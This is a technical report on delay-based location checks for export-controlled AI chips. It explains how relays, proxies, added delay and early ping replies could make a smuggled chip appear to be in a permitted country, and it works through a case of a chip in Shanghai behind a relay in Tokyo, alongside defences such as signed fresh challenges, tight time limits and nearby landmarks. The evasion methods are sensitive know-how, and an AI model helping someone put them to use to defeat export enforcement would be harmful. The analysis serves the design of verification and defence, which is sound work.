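# Relay and Proxy Attacks on Delay-Based Location Checks for AI Chips

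## How a timed challenge limits where a chip can be

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The rules govern sales, but a chip does not report where it goes after delivery, and many still end up in China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) gives one estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined. In a March 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that many of them went on to China in unmarked boxes, and that the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to show auditors (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). In the smuggling cases that *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) reviews, the chips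 themselves "reported nothing." Investigators tend to reconstruct such diversions months or years later from shipping and payment records.

A delay-based location check is one proposal for closing that gap. A trusted computer at a known place, called the landmark server, sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick answer has to come from nearby. Much of the case for using this on AI chips comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Satellite positioning, the obvious alternative, works poorly here because the signals often fail to reach a chip inside a data center, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), Avellar considers in-person inspections too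 costly for routine use and suggests timing as a first line of detection, with inspections where something looks wrong. Avellar also notes that timing shows little about a chip that is still in a crate or a warehouse.

### The check, step by step

1. At manufacture, the chip's maker places a secret signing key, the device key, inside the chip. The verifier holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.
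2. The landmark draws a fresh random number (the challenge), starts its clock and sends the number to the chip.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and sends the signature back.
4. The landmark stops its clock and checks the signature. The elapsed time is the round-trip time, or RTT.
5. The landmark converts the time into a distance.

Only the landmark's clock matters, so the owner of the chip gains nothing by tampering with the chip's own. The conversion in the last step is

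d = v × (RTT − t) / 2

where v is the speed of the signal and t is the time the chip spends on signing. The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. The result d is the distance bound: the chip may be nearer than d, but it cannot be farther away.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km in a vacuum. Suppose a reply arrives after 6.2 ms and signing takes 0.2 ms. That leaves 3 ms each way, so the chip is at most 600 km from the landmark if the signal went through fibre, and at most 900 km whatever it went through. A verifier should subtract no more than the time the chip's fastest possible signature would take, because every 0.1 ms subtracted in error takes 10 km off the fibre bound. Subtracting nothing is always safe but makes the bound looser.

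The distance bound can be calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, or in fibre, 200 km per millisecond. No attacker can beat the vacuum speed. An attacker with a radio or laser link could in principle beat the fibre speed, though IAPS points out that switching from fibre to radio and back at the two ends also takes time. But using the vacuum speed makes every bound 50% larger, and chips that are where they should be already have trouble appearing close because internet traffic does not travel in straight lines. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York, 7,500 km apart, that goes through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covers 11,050 km. After experiments with real delay measurements, IAPS guessed that correctly located chips would fail a check based on the vacuum speed quite often, perhaps more than half the time. Its worked examples use the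 fibre speed, and so do the figures below.

### Finding a chip and ruling out a country

To locate a chip, a verifier needs several landmarks. Each landmark's timing places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip lies where the circles overlap. Designers usually shrink the circles by replacing the physical signal speed with a curve fitted to measurements. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design outline that builds on the IAPS report of the same name, has the landmarks first ping one another across known distances and fit a curve that lies above roughly 95% of the results. Each landmark then pings the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. The outline cites research with a median error under 100 km.

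The owner can shift an estimate of this kind by delaying replies to some landmarks more than to others, which moves the overlap. IAPS cites work by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delay shifted the apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

Export enforcement often needs to know only whether the chip could be in a restricted country, and one fast reply to one landmark is enough to rule that out. Suppose the nearest restricted territory is 900 km from the landmark. Any reply that gives a bound below 900 km rules that territory out, even if the verifier doesn't know which town the chip is in. If signing takes 0.2 ms, any round trip shorter than 9.2 ms gives such a bound. The verifier can therefore set 9.2 ms as its time limit, the longest round-trip time it accepts as a pass. A smuggler then gains nothing by delaying replies, because a slow reply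 fails.

Answering the narrower question also takes fewer landmarks. IAPS expects that several dozen at most would cover the world, whereas AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take somewhat under five hundred.

A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, if the assumptions hold, but a slow reply proves very little about where it is. In the measurements IAPS looked at, the average round trip took about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is some nine times farther from Seoul. The verifier cannot yet clear a chip that fails, but the chip may well be in a permitted country behind a bad connection.

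### Why a detour cannot shorten the path

A relay is a machine, here in a permitted country, that forwards the landmark's challenge to a chip somewhere else and passes the chip's reply back. The landmark receives the reply from the relay's network address, with a valid signature from the genuine chip. The signature check therefore passes, and the landmark can detect the relay only from the response time.

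Call the landmark L, the relay P and the chip C. The signal has to go from L to P and on to C, and then all the way back. Two sides of a triangle together are never shorter than the third, so

LP + PC ≥ LC

and the round trip takes at least 2 × LC / v, plus the signing time. Put that into the formula for the distance bound and the answer comes out at LC or more. In other words, the circle the landmark draws still contains the real chip, whether or not the verifier suspects a relay.

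For example, suppose a relay is 50 km from the landmark and the chip is 1,500 km beyond the relay. The signal must travel 1,550 km each way, so the round trip takes 15.5 ms, not counting the time the chip needs to sign its reply. Looking up the relay's address would place the chip 50 km from the landmark. The round-trip time instead gives a bound of 1,550 km, and a time limit of 9.2 ms would reject the reply. A relay exactly on the straight line between the landmark and the chip adds no distance, but no number of relays can make the path shorter than that line.

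This argument has an important practical limit. It compares the relay with the shortest physical path, but the learned curves described above come from ordinary internet routes.

A round trip over the 11,050 km fibre route between Moscow and New York takes 110.5 ms, excluding queueing delays. The cities are 7,500 km apart, so a verifier who calibrated on routes like this one would allow about 68 km of distance per millisecond of round trip, where the physical limit is 100 km. If someone then ran a private fibre straight between the cities, ignoring the detours a real cable would need, the reply would come back in 75 ms. The calibrated curve would place the sender at most 5,100 km away, about 2,400 km less than the true distance. The triangle inequality still holds, but the curve was fitted to routes on the public internet, and a private line can be more direct.

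In 2013, Gondree and Peterson developed a delay-based method for locating cloud data. They assumed that remote sites have no private network much better than the internet, but conceded, in a passage that IAPS quotes, that "providers renting dark fiber may undermine such an assumption". Dark fiber is leased private optical line.

### Slack

Even without a private line, a relay may pass the check if the time limit is loose. The limit has to be somewhat loose because the delay in honest replies varies. Messages may queue in routers, the host computer may be busy, or the chip may have to wait to transmit over a shared radio cell. A limit set at the fastest honest reply would reject nearly every honest chip on nearly every attempt.

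Let T be the time limit and Tmin the fastest round trip of an honest chip at the approved site. The difference, T − Tmin, is the slack. A relay that lengthens the path by d kilometres each way adds 2d/v to the round trip. It passes as long as Tmin + 2d/v stays within T, which gives the longest relay that can hide:

d = v × (T − Tmin) / 2

In fibre, each kilometre of relay adds about 10 microseconds, so one millisecond of slack can hide a relay of about 100 km. Rajaraman and colleagues use this formula for chips that answer over a 5G radio link. They set T so that 99.9% of honest replies pass and one in a thousand causes a false alarm. A lower T would leave less room for a relay but cause more false alarms.

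The result is an estimate, not a guarantee, because T and Tmin both come from a finite sample and the formula assumes that, apart from the relay's added delay, every relayed reply is as fast as the fastest honest one. Most are slower, so a relay somewhat shorter than the hideable distance will still sometimes exceed the time limit, and repeated checks can detect this. The formula can also underestimate the hideable distance if the relay has a better connection to the landmark than the honest chip had, because the attacker's baseline delay is then below Tmin.

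How much slack a timed challenge can allow depends on how far the data center is from restricted territory. With three milliseconds of slack, a chip could be 300 km farther away by fibre and still pass. That hardly matters if the nearest restricted territory is 2,000 km away, but if the border is only 100 km away, a pass is nearly worthless as evidence that the chip hasn't crossed it.

Slack in the time limit does no harm as long as the limit is based on signal speed and the distance to restricted territory. Under the 9.2 ms limit from the earlier example, an honest chip 100 km from the landmark could answer in 1.2 ms, leaving 8 ms of slack, which could hide an 800 km relay. But a chip at the far end of that relay would be at most 900 km from the landmark, which is still outside restricted territory. Slack becomes a problem when honest replies are so slow or uneven that the verifier has to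 raise the limit above what that distance allows.

### Distance bounding and mafia fraud

Cryptographers encountered this problem with door locks and contactless cards long before AI chips. An attacker with a hidden card reader stands near you on a train while an accomplice across town holds a dummy card to your office lock. The two devices pass messages between your card and the lock, and the door opens. This is called "mafia fraud". *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) defines it as an attack in which the adversary relays the messages without altering or even understanding them. Loose time limits made such relays easy. ISO 14443, a standard for contactless cards, lets a card extend the reader's waiting time to as much as 4.949 seconds, enough for a relay over thousands of kilometres.

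Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first full countermeasure, a distance-bounding protocol, in 1993. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) describes its three phases. The prover (the card) first makes a cryptographic commitment, which it cannot change later. The verifier then sends a single bit in each of n rapid rounds, and the prover answers each with a single bit. Finally, the prover opens the commitment and signs the whole exchange. An attacker too far away to fetch the right answer in time has to guess, and the chance of guessing every bit correctly is (1/2)^n, about one in a million for 20 rounds.

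Brands and Chaum kept the signature out of the timed rounds, which makes sense at the scale of a door, where a microsecond of computation corresponds to 150 m of distance. A check that only has to tell countries apart can tolerate a larger error. Spending a tenth of a millisecond on signing corresponds to only 10 km, so an AI chip can sign while the clock runs.

*Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (2009) sorts the attacks by who is cheating. In distance fraud, the card misrepresents its distance. In mafia fraud, the card and the reader are both honest, and an intruder works between them. In terrorist fraud, the card helps the intruder. A relayed AI chip belongs with mafia fraud even though its owner is dishonest, because the chip still runs its maker's firmware and signs what reaches it. The owner controls only the machines and cables around it.

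### What the check takes for granted

That classification holds only if the owner has not extracted the chip's key. Brands and Chaum left terrorist fraud as an open problem, and *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* leaves out any protocol that an attacker can defeat by recovering the key. A device in a permitted country that holds a copy of the key can answer on time wherever the chip is. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the die itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might still be able to extract it.

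The challenge must also be unpredictable. If the owner could guess next week's challenges, the distant chip could sign them today, and a machine beside the landmark could return the stored signatures almost immediately. The verifier can prevent this by sending a new, long random number each time. This is probably the easiest condition to meet. A tight time limit is much harder because it depends on networks that the verifier does not run.

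Finally, the landmark must be where the verifier thinks it is and report its times truthfully. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which false times from a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. An attacker who controls a landmark's clock does not need a relay, so the rest of this report assumes that the landmarks are honest.

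## Unsigned pings: when the proxy answers for itself

Companies were trying to locate remote computers long before anyone proposed it for AI chips. A streaming service wants to know whether a viewer is in a country where it holds the rights, and a bank whether a card payment comes from a plausible place. Many of the published attacks on delay-based location come from this field, which usually measures delay with pings. A ping is a small packet that asks a machine to send the same data back, and the sender times the reply. Operating systems answer pings automatically and do not sign the reply, so the sender learns only that some machine at that address answered.

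A proxy, such as a VPN server, is an intermediary whose network address the verifier sees in place of the device's. When a landmark pings that address, the proxy's operating system replies and doesn't forward the ping. If the proxy is 50 km away, the landmark measures a round trip of about 0.5 ms, which correctly shows that the responder is within 50 km. The measurement would be the same if the device were next door, on another continent or switched off. Extra landmarks and tighter time limits don't help, because the pings never reach the device.

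*Dude, where's that IP?* (Gill, Ganjali and colleagues, 2010) excludes this attack by assuming that measurements reach the target. Otherwise, an attacker could "trivially" win by placing a proxy at the false location to answer the measurements and forward everything else. For cloud customers, the paper suggests putting a secret key inside a tamper-proof virtual machine. A dishonest cloud provider would then have to run a copy of the machine at the false location, which is the expense it was trying to avoid.

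Timing can help locate a device hidden behind a proxy if only that device can produce the answer. Gill and colleagues describe earlier work by Castelluccia and colleagues on illegal websites whose operators hid the server behind a changing set of infected computers. Castelluccia's team timed web requests, which the infected computers had to pass on to the server, and subtracted the delay those computers added. In tests on servers in known locations, the median error was 100 km.

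### Where commercial proxies really are

Pings and similar measurements can still show where the proxy itself is. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) tested 2,269 VPN servers from seven providers, which advertised them as being in 222 countries and territories. The researchers had tried to monitor internet censorship through VPN servers, but could not reproduce what volunteers inside a censoring country had reported, and wondered whether the servers were in that country.

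Roughly 90% of the servers ignored pings, so the team timed connections from a computer in Frankfurt, through each proxy, to landmarks in known places. Each time is the sum of two legs, Frankfurt to proxy and proxy to landmark. To estimate the first leg, the team had the Frankfurt computer connect to itself through the proxy, which covers that leg twice, and took about half the result. If this loop takes 40 ms and the connection to a landmark takes 35 ms, the first leg takes about 20 ms. That leaves 15 ms for the second leg, which puts the proxy at most 1,500 km from the landmark.

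To turn these delays into a region on the map, the team adapted an older method called constraint-based geolocation. It overlaps circles around the landmarks, as in the chip designs, but fits a straight line to each landmark's pings instead of a curve. The team first tested the method on 190 computers whose owners had reported their locations. The overlap covered the true location for 90% of them, while three more elaborate methods drew regions that were too small and missed it for about half or more. After the team added physical limits on signal speed and discarded circles that were inconsistent with the rest, the region covered every test computer.

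For 989 of the 2,269 proxies, the region lay entirely inside the advertised country. For 638, or 28%, it lay entirely outside, and 401 of those were not even on the advertised continent. The abstract rounds the 28% up to a third. The other 642 remained uncertain, even after the team used data center locations and network records to settle 353 unclear cases. Many of the servers were in countries with cheap, reliable hosting, such as Germany and the Netherlands. Databases that match network addresses to places tended to list the country the provider advertised, so an address lookup would often have given the wrong country even for the proxy.

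Weinberg and colleagues could separate the delays of the two legs because they were the proxy's customers and knew where their own computer was. A landmark that receives a chip's reply through a relay measures only the total delay, which is enough to calculate a distance bound.

### Moving an estimate by adding delay

Gill and colleagues tested an attacker who has no proxy. The target answers its own pings and uses the selective delays mentioned earlier.

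A straight cable 1,000 km long connects landmarks A and B, and the target is on it, 300 km from A. Honest replies give distance bounds of 300 km from A and 700 km from B, and the two circles meet only at the target. To appear 700 km from A, the target would have to raise the bound from A to 700 km and cut the bound from B to 300 km. It can raise the first by delaying its reply to A by 4 ms, but it can't cut the second because it can't make its reply to B arrive any sooner. The circles now overlap along the cable from 300 to 700 km from A. A verifier who takes the middle of the overlap places the target 500 km from A, a shift of 200 km instead of the intended 400 km.

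To measure how well this works on the internet, Gill's team simulated the attack using real delays from 50 North American computers on the PlanetLab research network. Each computer served in turn as the target, with the other 49 as landmarks, and tried 50 false locations, for a total of 2,500 attempts. When the false location was in North America, the estimate was typically 1,143 km away from it. This error grew by about 0.7 km for each extra kilometre the attacker tried to move the target. Knowing how the landmarks converted delay into distance reduced the attacker's median error to 671 km. When the false location was overseas, the estimate was never closer to it than 4,947 km.

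Added delay also makes the overlap larger, which a verifier can check. Gill's team considered a rule that discards any result with an overlap of more than a million square kilometres, about the size of Texas and California together. Under this rule, 36% of attempts within North America escaped detection, as did 74% of attempted moves of less than 1,000 km. IAPS overstates this result in the summary mentioned earlier, because the 1,000 km is how far the attacker tried to move, and most attempts ended well away from the chosen spot. The attacker with inside knowledge was more accurate but easier to catch, and the same rule discarded 83% of its results.

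A target can appear to be across a border even when it can't control its apparent location accurately. The three targets in Canada appeared to be in the United States in 65% of their attempts. On the imaginary cable, suppose the first 400 km from A is restricted territory. The target, at 300 km, is inside it, but its estimated location, at 500 km, is outside. A verifier who checks only the estimate would pass the target, even though the overlap still includes the restricted stretch from 300 to 400 km. Checking the whole overlap would reveal this, because added delay only enlarges the circles and the true location always stays inside them.

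A target in Europe could not use added delay to appear to be inside a ring of North American landmarks, because it would have to shorten its delay to all of them. Gill and colleagues advise verifiers to place landmarks inside the region they want to protect.

They also tested methods that both time the target and map the routers along the path. These were more accurate with honest targets, but they gave a dishonest target more evidence it could forge. An attacker with its own large network could invent routers, and every European target that tried to appear in the United States this way succeeded. The regions did not grow, so the size rule did not detect the attack. The anonymous design outline that builds on the IAPS report suggests route tracing and router records as secondary checks on AI chips. A verifier could reasonably use these checks to raise suspicion about a chip, but not to clear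 it.

### Replies that leave before the request arrives

Gill's team assumed that an attacker can only lengthen delays. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot (2017), in *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation*, showed that an attacker can also shorten them when the landmark uses ordinary pings. Common ping programs send requests at regular intervals with predictable contents, so a target can send its reply before the request arrives. If the true round trip takes 40 ms and the reply leaves 30 ms early, the landmark measures 10 ms. The request and reply crossed on the way, so the 10 ms isn't a real round-trip time, and neither message travelled faster than light.

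The researchers used recorded delays to model 2,550 attempts, with 51 attackers and 122 landmarks around the world. Half the attempts aimed for a target at least 7,600 km away. Against constraint-based geolocation, attackers who could only add delay, and who estimated internet speeds as Gill's team had, missed the target by a median of 6,300 km. A better estimate of internet speeds cut the median miss to 3,800 km. Being able to shorten delays as well cut it to 1,100 km, and more than 50 attempts then landed within 100 km of the target.

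Checking region size was a poor defence here. A rule that discarded regions larger than two million square kilometres would have rejected 8% of honest targets and still accepted 71% of the forgeries.

The researchers suggest several repairs. The landmark should keep its own record of when it sent each request, because some ping programs read the send time from the reply, where the target can alter it. Each request should also contain unpredictable data, which prevents early replies because the target can't echo the data until it arrives. Sending requests at irregular intervals only makes early replies harder to time.

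But any machine can echo a random number. If a proxy in a permitted country does so, the landmark is again measuring the delay to the proxy, not the device.

### Client Presence Verification

*CPV* (2015), by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, takes a different approach, called Client Presence Verification. It tests a device's claimed location instead of estimating an unknown one. The verifier picks three servers that form a triangle around the claimed location. Each server sends the device a signed timestamp, and the device forwards it to all three servers, which record when it arrives.

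The method uses one-way delays because internet routes are often faster in one direction. Between 80 pairs of servers, the faster direction took less than half as long as the slower one in 13% of cases. Halving a round trip would mix the two. Each forwarded timestamp instead gives the time from one server to the device plus the time from the device to another server. For each pair of servers the method keeps the smaller of the two sums, one for each direction. With m₁₂, m₁₃ and m₂₃ for the three sums that remain, the estimated delay between the device and server 1 is

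x₁ = (m₁₂ + m₁₃ − m₂₃) / 2

and the other two follow in the same way. Sums of 7, 8 and 9 ms, for example, give delays of 3, 4 and 5 ms.

The servers then treat delays as lengths. Lines from the device to the three servers make three small triangles. If the device is inside the large triangle formed by the servers, the small ones fill it exactly. If the device is outside, their combined area is greater. Real delays never fit perfectly, so the servers allow some tolerance, repeat the test many times and accept the device if it passes often enough.

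A device can lower one of its estimated delays by holding back a timestamp. If the third sum in the example rises from 9 to 13 ms, the first delay falls from 3 ms to 1 ms. The researchers prove that this cannot bring an outside device into the triangle, because the other two delays rise. But the proof assumes that delays behave like distances on a plane, and internet delays often don't. For half the devices in their experiment, more than a quarter of the measured triangles had one side longer than the other two combined, which is impossible on a plane. In the round-trip check, added delay never makes any distance bound smaller. A verifier who used these one-way delays as separate bounds for an AI chip would lose that advantage.

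The experiment used 80 computers in the United States and Canada and 34 triangles, the largest about the size of Spain. In 2,447 trials, 146 devices were inside the triangle they claimed and 2,301 were outside. The method wrongly rejected about 12% to 13% of the honest devices and wrongly accepted 7% to 9% of the others. After the researchers excluded honest devices close to an edge, the false rejection rate fell to about 2% and the false acceptance rate to about 1%.

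These figures are probably too favourable. The researchers chose each triangle's tolerance and pass mark knowing which devices were inside, then counted errors on the same devices, with only about four honest devices per triangle. The outside devices falsely claimed to be inside but did not tamper with delays or use proxies, so the claim that the method resists those attacks is supported only by argument.

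Abdou and colleagues expect an ordinary proxy to fail because it forwards the timestamps along with all its other traffic, so the measured time includes the leg to the real device. They acknowledge that a purpose-built proxy could pick out the timestamps and return them itself, and suggest proof of work, a computing puzzle that makes relaying computationally demanding. The underlying weakness is that the servers sign the timestamps but the device signs nothing, so the signatures don't prove which machine sent a timestamp back.

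Another response is to detect the proxy and treat it as suspicious. *SNITCH* (Schwartz, Manor and Otung, 2025) uses geolocation to look for VPN servers because passive detection methods, though more than 95% accurate, depend on prior knowledge. Longer delays on other traffic can also reveal a proxy that answers pings itself but forwards the rest. Neither method locates the device, and an honest data center may also put a gateway in front of its machines.

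### What a signature on a fresh challenge changes

The repairs to the ping address two separate weaknesses, and a location check for AI chips needs both.

| What the landmark expects back | Can a reply leave early? | Can a proxy answer for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Echo of predictable data | Yes | Yes |
| Echo of a fresh random number | No | Yes |
| Device's signature on predictable data | Yes | Yes, with signatures collected beforehand |
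| Device's signature on a fresh random number | No | Only if it holds a key the verifier accepts |

Whether a proxy can answer signed challenges itself depends on where the key is. If a session key is in the host computer's memory, the proxy may be able to use it to sign responses. If the key exists only inside the chip, a relay has to forward the challenge and wait for the signature, so it can only add delay.

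That delay still misleads a verifier who wants a single point on a map. In the earlier example of the 1,000 km cable, suppose a relay sits 300 km from landmark A, with the chip another 1,000 km of fibre behind it. The detour adds 10 ms to both round trips, so the bounds become 1,300 km from A and 1,700 km from B. Along the line of the cable, the circles overlap from 700 km behind A to 1,300 km in front of it. The middle of that stretch is 300 km from A, where the relay is, and the only sign of the distant chip is the overlap's 2,000 km width.

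IAPS points out that a chip in Russian territory could add delay until the area it might be in also covered Latvia, Poland or Sweden. That would help the smuggler if the verifier passed every chip that might be in a permitted country, but not if the verifier used a time limit that rules out restricted territory.

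## A chip in Shanghai behind a relay in Tokyo

IAPS illustrates its time limit with a case in Japan. A Japanese company buys a controlled AI chip and installs it in central Tokyo. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, about 400 km away. The signal takes 4.665 ms each way, long enough to cover at most 933 km of fibre. IAPS concludes that the chip is very unlikely to be in China.

In a second version, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese firm, which runs it in Shanghai. The signal now takes 24.24 ms each way, so the distance bound grows to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius around Osaka covers most of China, but also all of Japan, South Korea and the Philippines.

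The delays are real measurements between servers, but no chip signed a response. They come from *Global Ping Statistics*, for which WonderNetwork sends 30 pings between servers in two cities and publishes the average. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, lists a round trip of 9 ms between Osaka and a measuring point near Tokyo, which is close to the 9.33 ms that IAPS's figure implies.

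### Adding the relay

We can add a relay to IAPS's example. Suppose the Chinese firm keeps the chip in Shanghai but leaves a small relay server in the Tokyo data center, at the network address the verifier has on file.

The relay delays below are calculated, not measured, and do not come from IAPS. They use the shortest distances over the earth's surface: about 1,760 km from Shanghai to Tokyo, 1,360 km from Shanghai to Osaka and 400 km from Tokyo to Osaka. "Perfect fibre" means a cable that follows the shortest route and has no equipment to slow the signal, so real cables are slower. None of the figures includes signing time.

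| Path to the Osaka landmark | One way | Round trip | Distance bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip in Tokyo, measured | 4.7 ms | 9.3 ms | 933 km |
| Chip in Shanghai, perfect fibre straight to Osaka | 6.8 ms | 13.6 ms | 1,360 km |
| Chip in Shanghai, relay in Tokyo, perfect fibre throughout | 10.8 ms | 21.5 ms | 2,150 km |
| Chip in Shanghai, relay in Tokyo, perfect fibre only between those two | 13.5 ms | 26.9 ms | 2,690 km |
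| Chip in Shanghai, ordinary internet, measured | 24.2 ms | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km |

The leg between Shanghai and Tokyo adds 8.8 ms each way, almost twice the honest chip's entire one-way delay, so no improvement to the line between Tokyo and Osaka can make up for it. The firm would get a shorter delay by removing the relay and running perfect fibre straight to Osaka, but the signal would still take 6.8 ms each way, about 2 ms longer than from the honest chip.

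This result depends on the signal staying in fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would take 4.5 ms to travel straight from Shanghai to Osaka, slightly less than the honest chip's delay. A path through Tokyo would still take 7.2 ms.

A verifier who looked only at the two measured round trips in the table, 9.3 and 48.5 ms, might set the time limit halfway between them, at about 29 ms. That limit would reject a chip in Shanghai on the ordinary internet but accept the same chip behind a well-connected relay, where the round trip takes 26.9 ms.

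### A margin of 24 kilometres

The part of China closest to Osaka is near Hunchun in the northeast, where China, Russia and North Korea meet, rather than Shanghai. It is about 957 km from Osaka, so to rule out all of China, the landmark must receive a reply within 9.57 ms. The chip in Tokyo has 0.24 ms to spare, equivalent to 24 km. If it took 0.3 ms to sign and the verifier did not subtract that time, it would fail the check.

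The nearby Russian coast is slightly closer still, at about 940 km, and part of North Korea is well inside the 933 km circle. IAPS acknowledges the North Korean problem in a footnote, but argues that a chip there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 ms because the country is so poorly connected, and that the chip's network address and route would look odd. That is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of North Korea's networks, since the timing alone does not exclude the country.

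Even the 24 km margin exists only on a good route. Microsoft reported a median round trip of 13 to 14 ms between its Tokyo and Osaka cloud regions for the 30 days to June 19, 2024. An honest chip answering over that route would be placed within 1,300 to 1,400 km of Osaka, and the upper end of that range includes Shanghai. Raising the limit to 14 ms would let the honest chip pass about half the time, but a chip in Shanghai with perfect fibre to Osaka could then pass too.

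A better remedy is to put a landmark in Tokyo. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, checked the locations of rented GPUs with RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices. The device closest to one GPU recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms, which put the GPU within 79 km of that device. When they used a sparser set of landmarks, their tightest limit put a machine in Sofia within 3,168 km of a landmark, and they could not rule out Reykjavik.

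Suppose a landmark in Tokyo also gets a reply from the honest chip in 0.79 ms. The nearest Chinese territory is about 1,080 km from Tokyo, so the time limit can be 10.8 ms, which leaves the chip 10 ms to spare instead of 0.24 ms. A relay in Tokyo would still need at least 17.6 ms to fetch an answer from Shanghai. Lowering the limit to 10 ms would also exclude North Korea, because all of it is more than 1,000 km from Tokyo.

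With this much room, the verifier can also base its limit on the speed of light in a vacuum rather than in fibre. At that speed, a signal makes the round trip to China, 1,080 km away, in 7.2 ms. With a 7.2 ms limit, the honest chip still passes easily, and no radio or laser link can bring a reply from China in time. For a verifier in Osaka, the corresponding limit would be 6.4 ms, and the honest chip would fail.

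IAPS very roughly estimates that a landmark costs $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, Tokyo could easily have more than one, which would protect against a mistake in a landmark's recorded location. In Alpay and Alpay's test, one of 169 measuring devices reported an impossibly short round trip because its registered location was wrong. The researchers could discard that result because it contradicted the other 168, but a verifier with only one landmark in Tokyo couldn't make that comparison.

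Some cities are too close to restricted territory for even a nearby landmark to help much. Seoul is about 40 km from North Korea, so a 79 km bound there would not rule out a chip across the border.

### What a failed check means

IAPS says of the chip in Shanghai that "it cannot be ruled out that this chip is in China" and recommends further investigation. This caution is appropriate because a chip that really was in Tokyo would fail in the same way if it answered Osaka over Microsoft's route. The chip's operator can also stop answering, which is no easier to interpret because the chip may be in Shanghai or someone may have changed a firewall setting in Tokyo.

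The verifier can avoid many false alarms by pinging the chip again and keeping the fastest reply. Averaging the replies, as in the IAPS example, makes a chip that is at its declared location look farther away than its fastest reply would. The design outline based on the IAPS report recommends repeating the whole set of about 20 pings over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

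Suppose only one honest reply in ten arrives within the limit. If the attempts are independent, all 20 replies will be too slow about 12% of the time. With 100 attempts, that falls to about 0.003%. But congestion can last for hours, so 100 attempts in one minute are much less likely to produce a reply within the limit than 100 spread over a week.

Extra attempts do not help the chip in Shanghai if the time limit is based on the distance to China, because even its fastest reply through fibre takes at least 13.6 ms for the round trip to Osaka. With a looser limit, extra attempts help the relay too, and one fast reply out of 20 may be enough to pass.

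A chip's earlier results can help explain a failure. IAPS suggests recording each chip's normal delay and investigating sudden changes. If a chip answered Osaka in 9.3 ms for months and then began taking 27 ms, someone might have moved it to Shanghai and left a relay behind, or the data center might have changed its internet provider. A test server in the same building would help tell these explanations apart, because a new provider would probably slow its replies too.

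*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI treaties, points out that a failed technical check does not reveal its cause. If operators can always blame a malfunction, the check deters few of them, but if the verifier treats every fault as cheating, false accusations will soon wreck the agreement. The essay recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. For the Osaka landmark, such a test would quickly show that chips with honest operators always fail on some routes between the two cities.

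When a chip keeps failing its timing checks, someone has to look for it by other means. Besides inspections, Avellar proposes asking owners to send in chips chosen at random by serial number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check that it was genuine. A verifier could send the same request for a chip that had failed its timing checks. The firm might still meet the deadline, since Shanghai is only about three hours from Tokyo by air, but it would have to pull the chip out of a working server and get it through customs unnoticed, which would be hard to do repeatedly for a large cluster.

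### Comparing a ping with a signed reply

A slow signed reply may be due to congestion or to a hidden leg behind the relay. One proposed test tries to tell these apart by timing two messages. The landmark sends an ordinary ping to the chip's reported address and then a challenge for the chip to sign. If the machine at that address is next to the chip, the second round trip should be longer only by the signing time, which the manufacturer can measure in advance. Any further difference suggests that the challenge went somewhere else:

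hidden round trip = signed round trip − ping round trip − signing time

Suppose signing takes 0.2 ms. For the honest chip in Tokyo, the ping takes 9.3 ms and the signed reply 9.5 ms, so signing accounts for the whole difference. If congestion adds 20 ms to both, the difference stays the same. A simple relay answers the ping itself in 9.3 ms but has to fetch the signature from Shanghai, so the signed reply takes 27.1 ms. Subtracting the ping and the signing time leaves 17.6 ms, enough for a round trip over 1,760 km of fibre.

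Websites can use a similar comparison to find visitors who connect through proxies. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) compares delays at different layers of the connection and proposes this as a lightweight first step for labelling proxies.

For AI chips, the two measurements have to be comparable. Opening an encrypted connection takes more than one round trip, and each extra round trip between Osaka and Tokyo would look like another 930 km of hidden fibre. The landmark should therefore open the connection first and then time a single challenge. Pings can also be unreliable, because networks often give them low priority. A slow ping reduces the difference between the two measurements, so a hidden leg can go undetected.

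A more serious objection is that the relay can delay its own answer to the ping. If it waits 17.6 ms before replying, the ping takes 26.9 ms and the signed reply takes 27.1 ms, so comparing the two times no longer reveals the hidden leg. The verifier can ping other addresses in the same data center, and if they answer in 9 ms, the slow one stands out. But the owner may control those machines too, or the chip's server may have a worse connection than its neighbours.

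The proposal also suggests calculating the chip's distance from the hidden leg instead of the total delay. This would keep legitimate chips on congested routes from failing the check, but it would also help smugglers. The relay could slow its ping replies until the apparent hidden leg fell to zero, which would make a chip in Shanghai appear to be next to the server in Tokyo.

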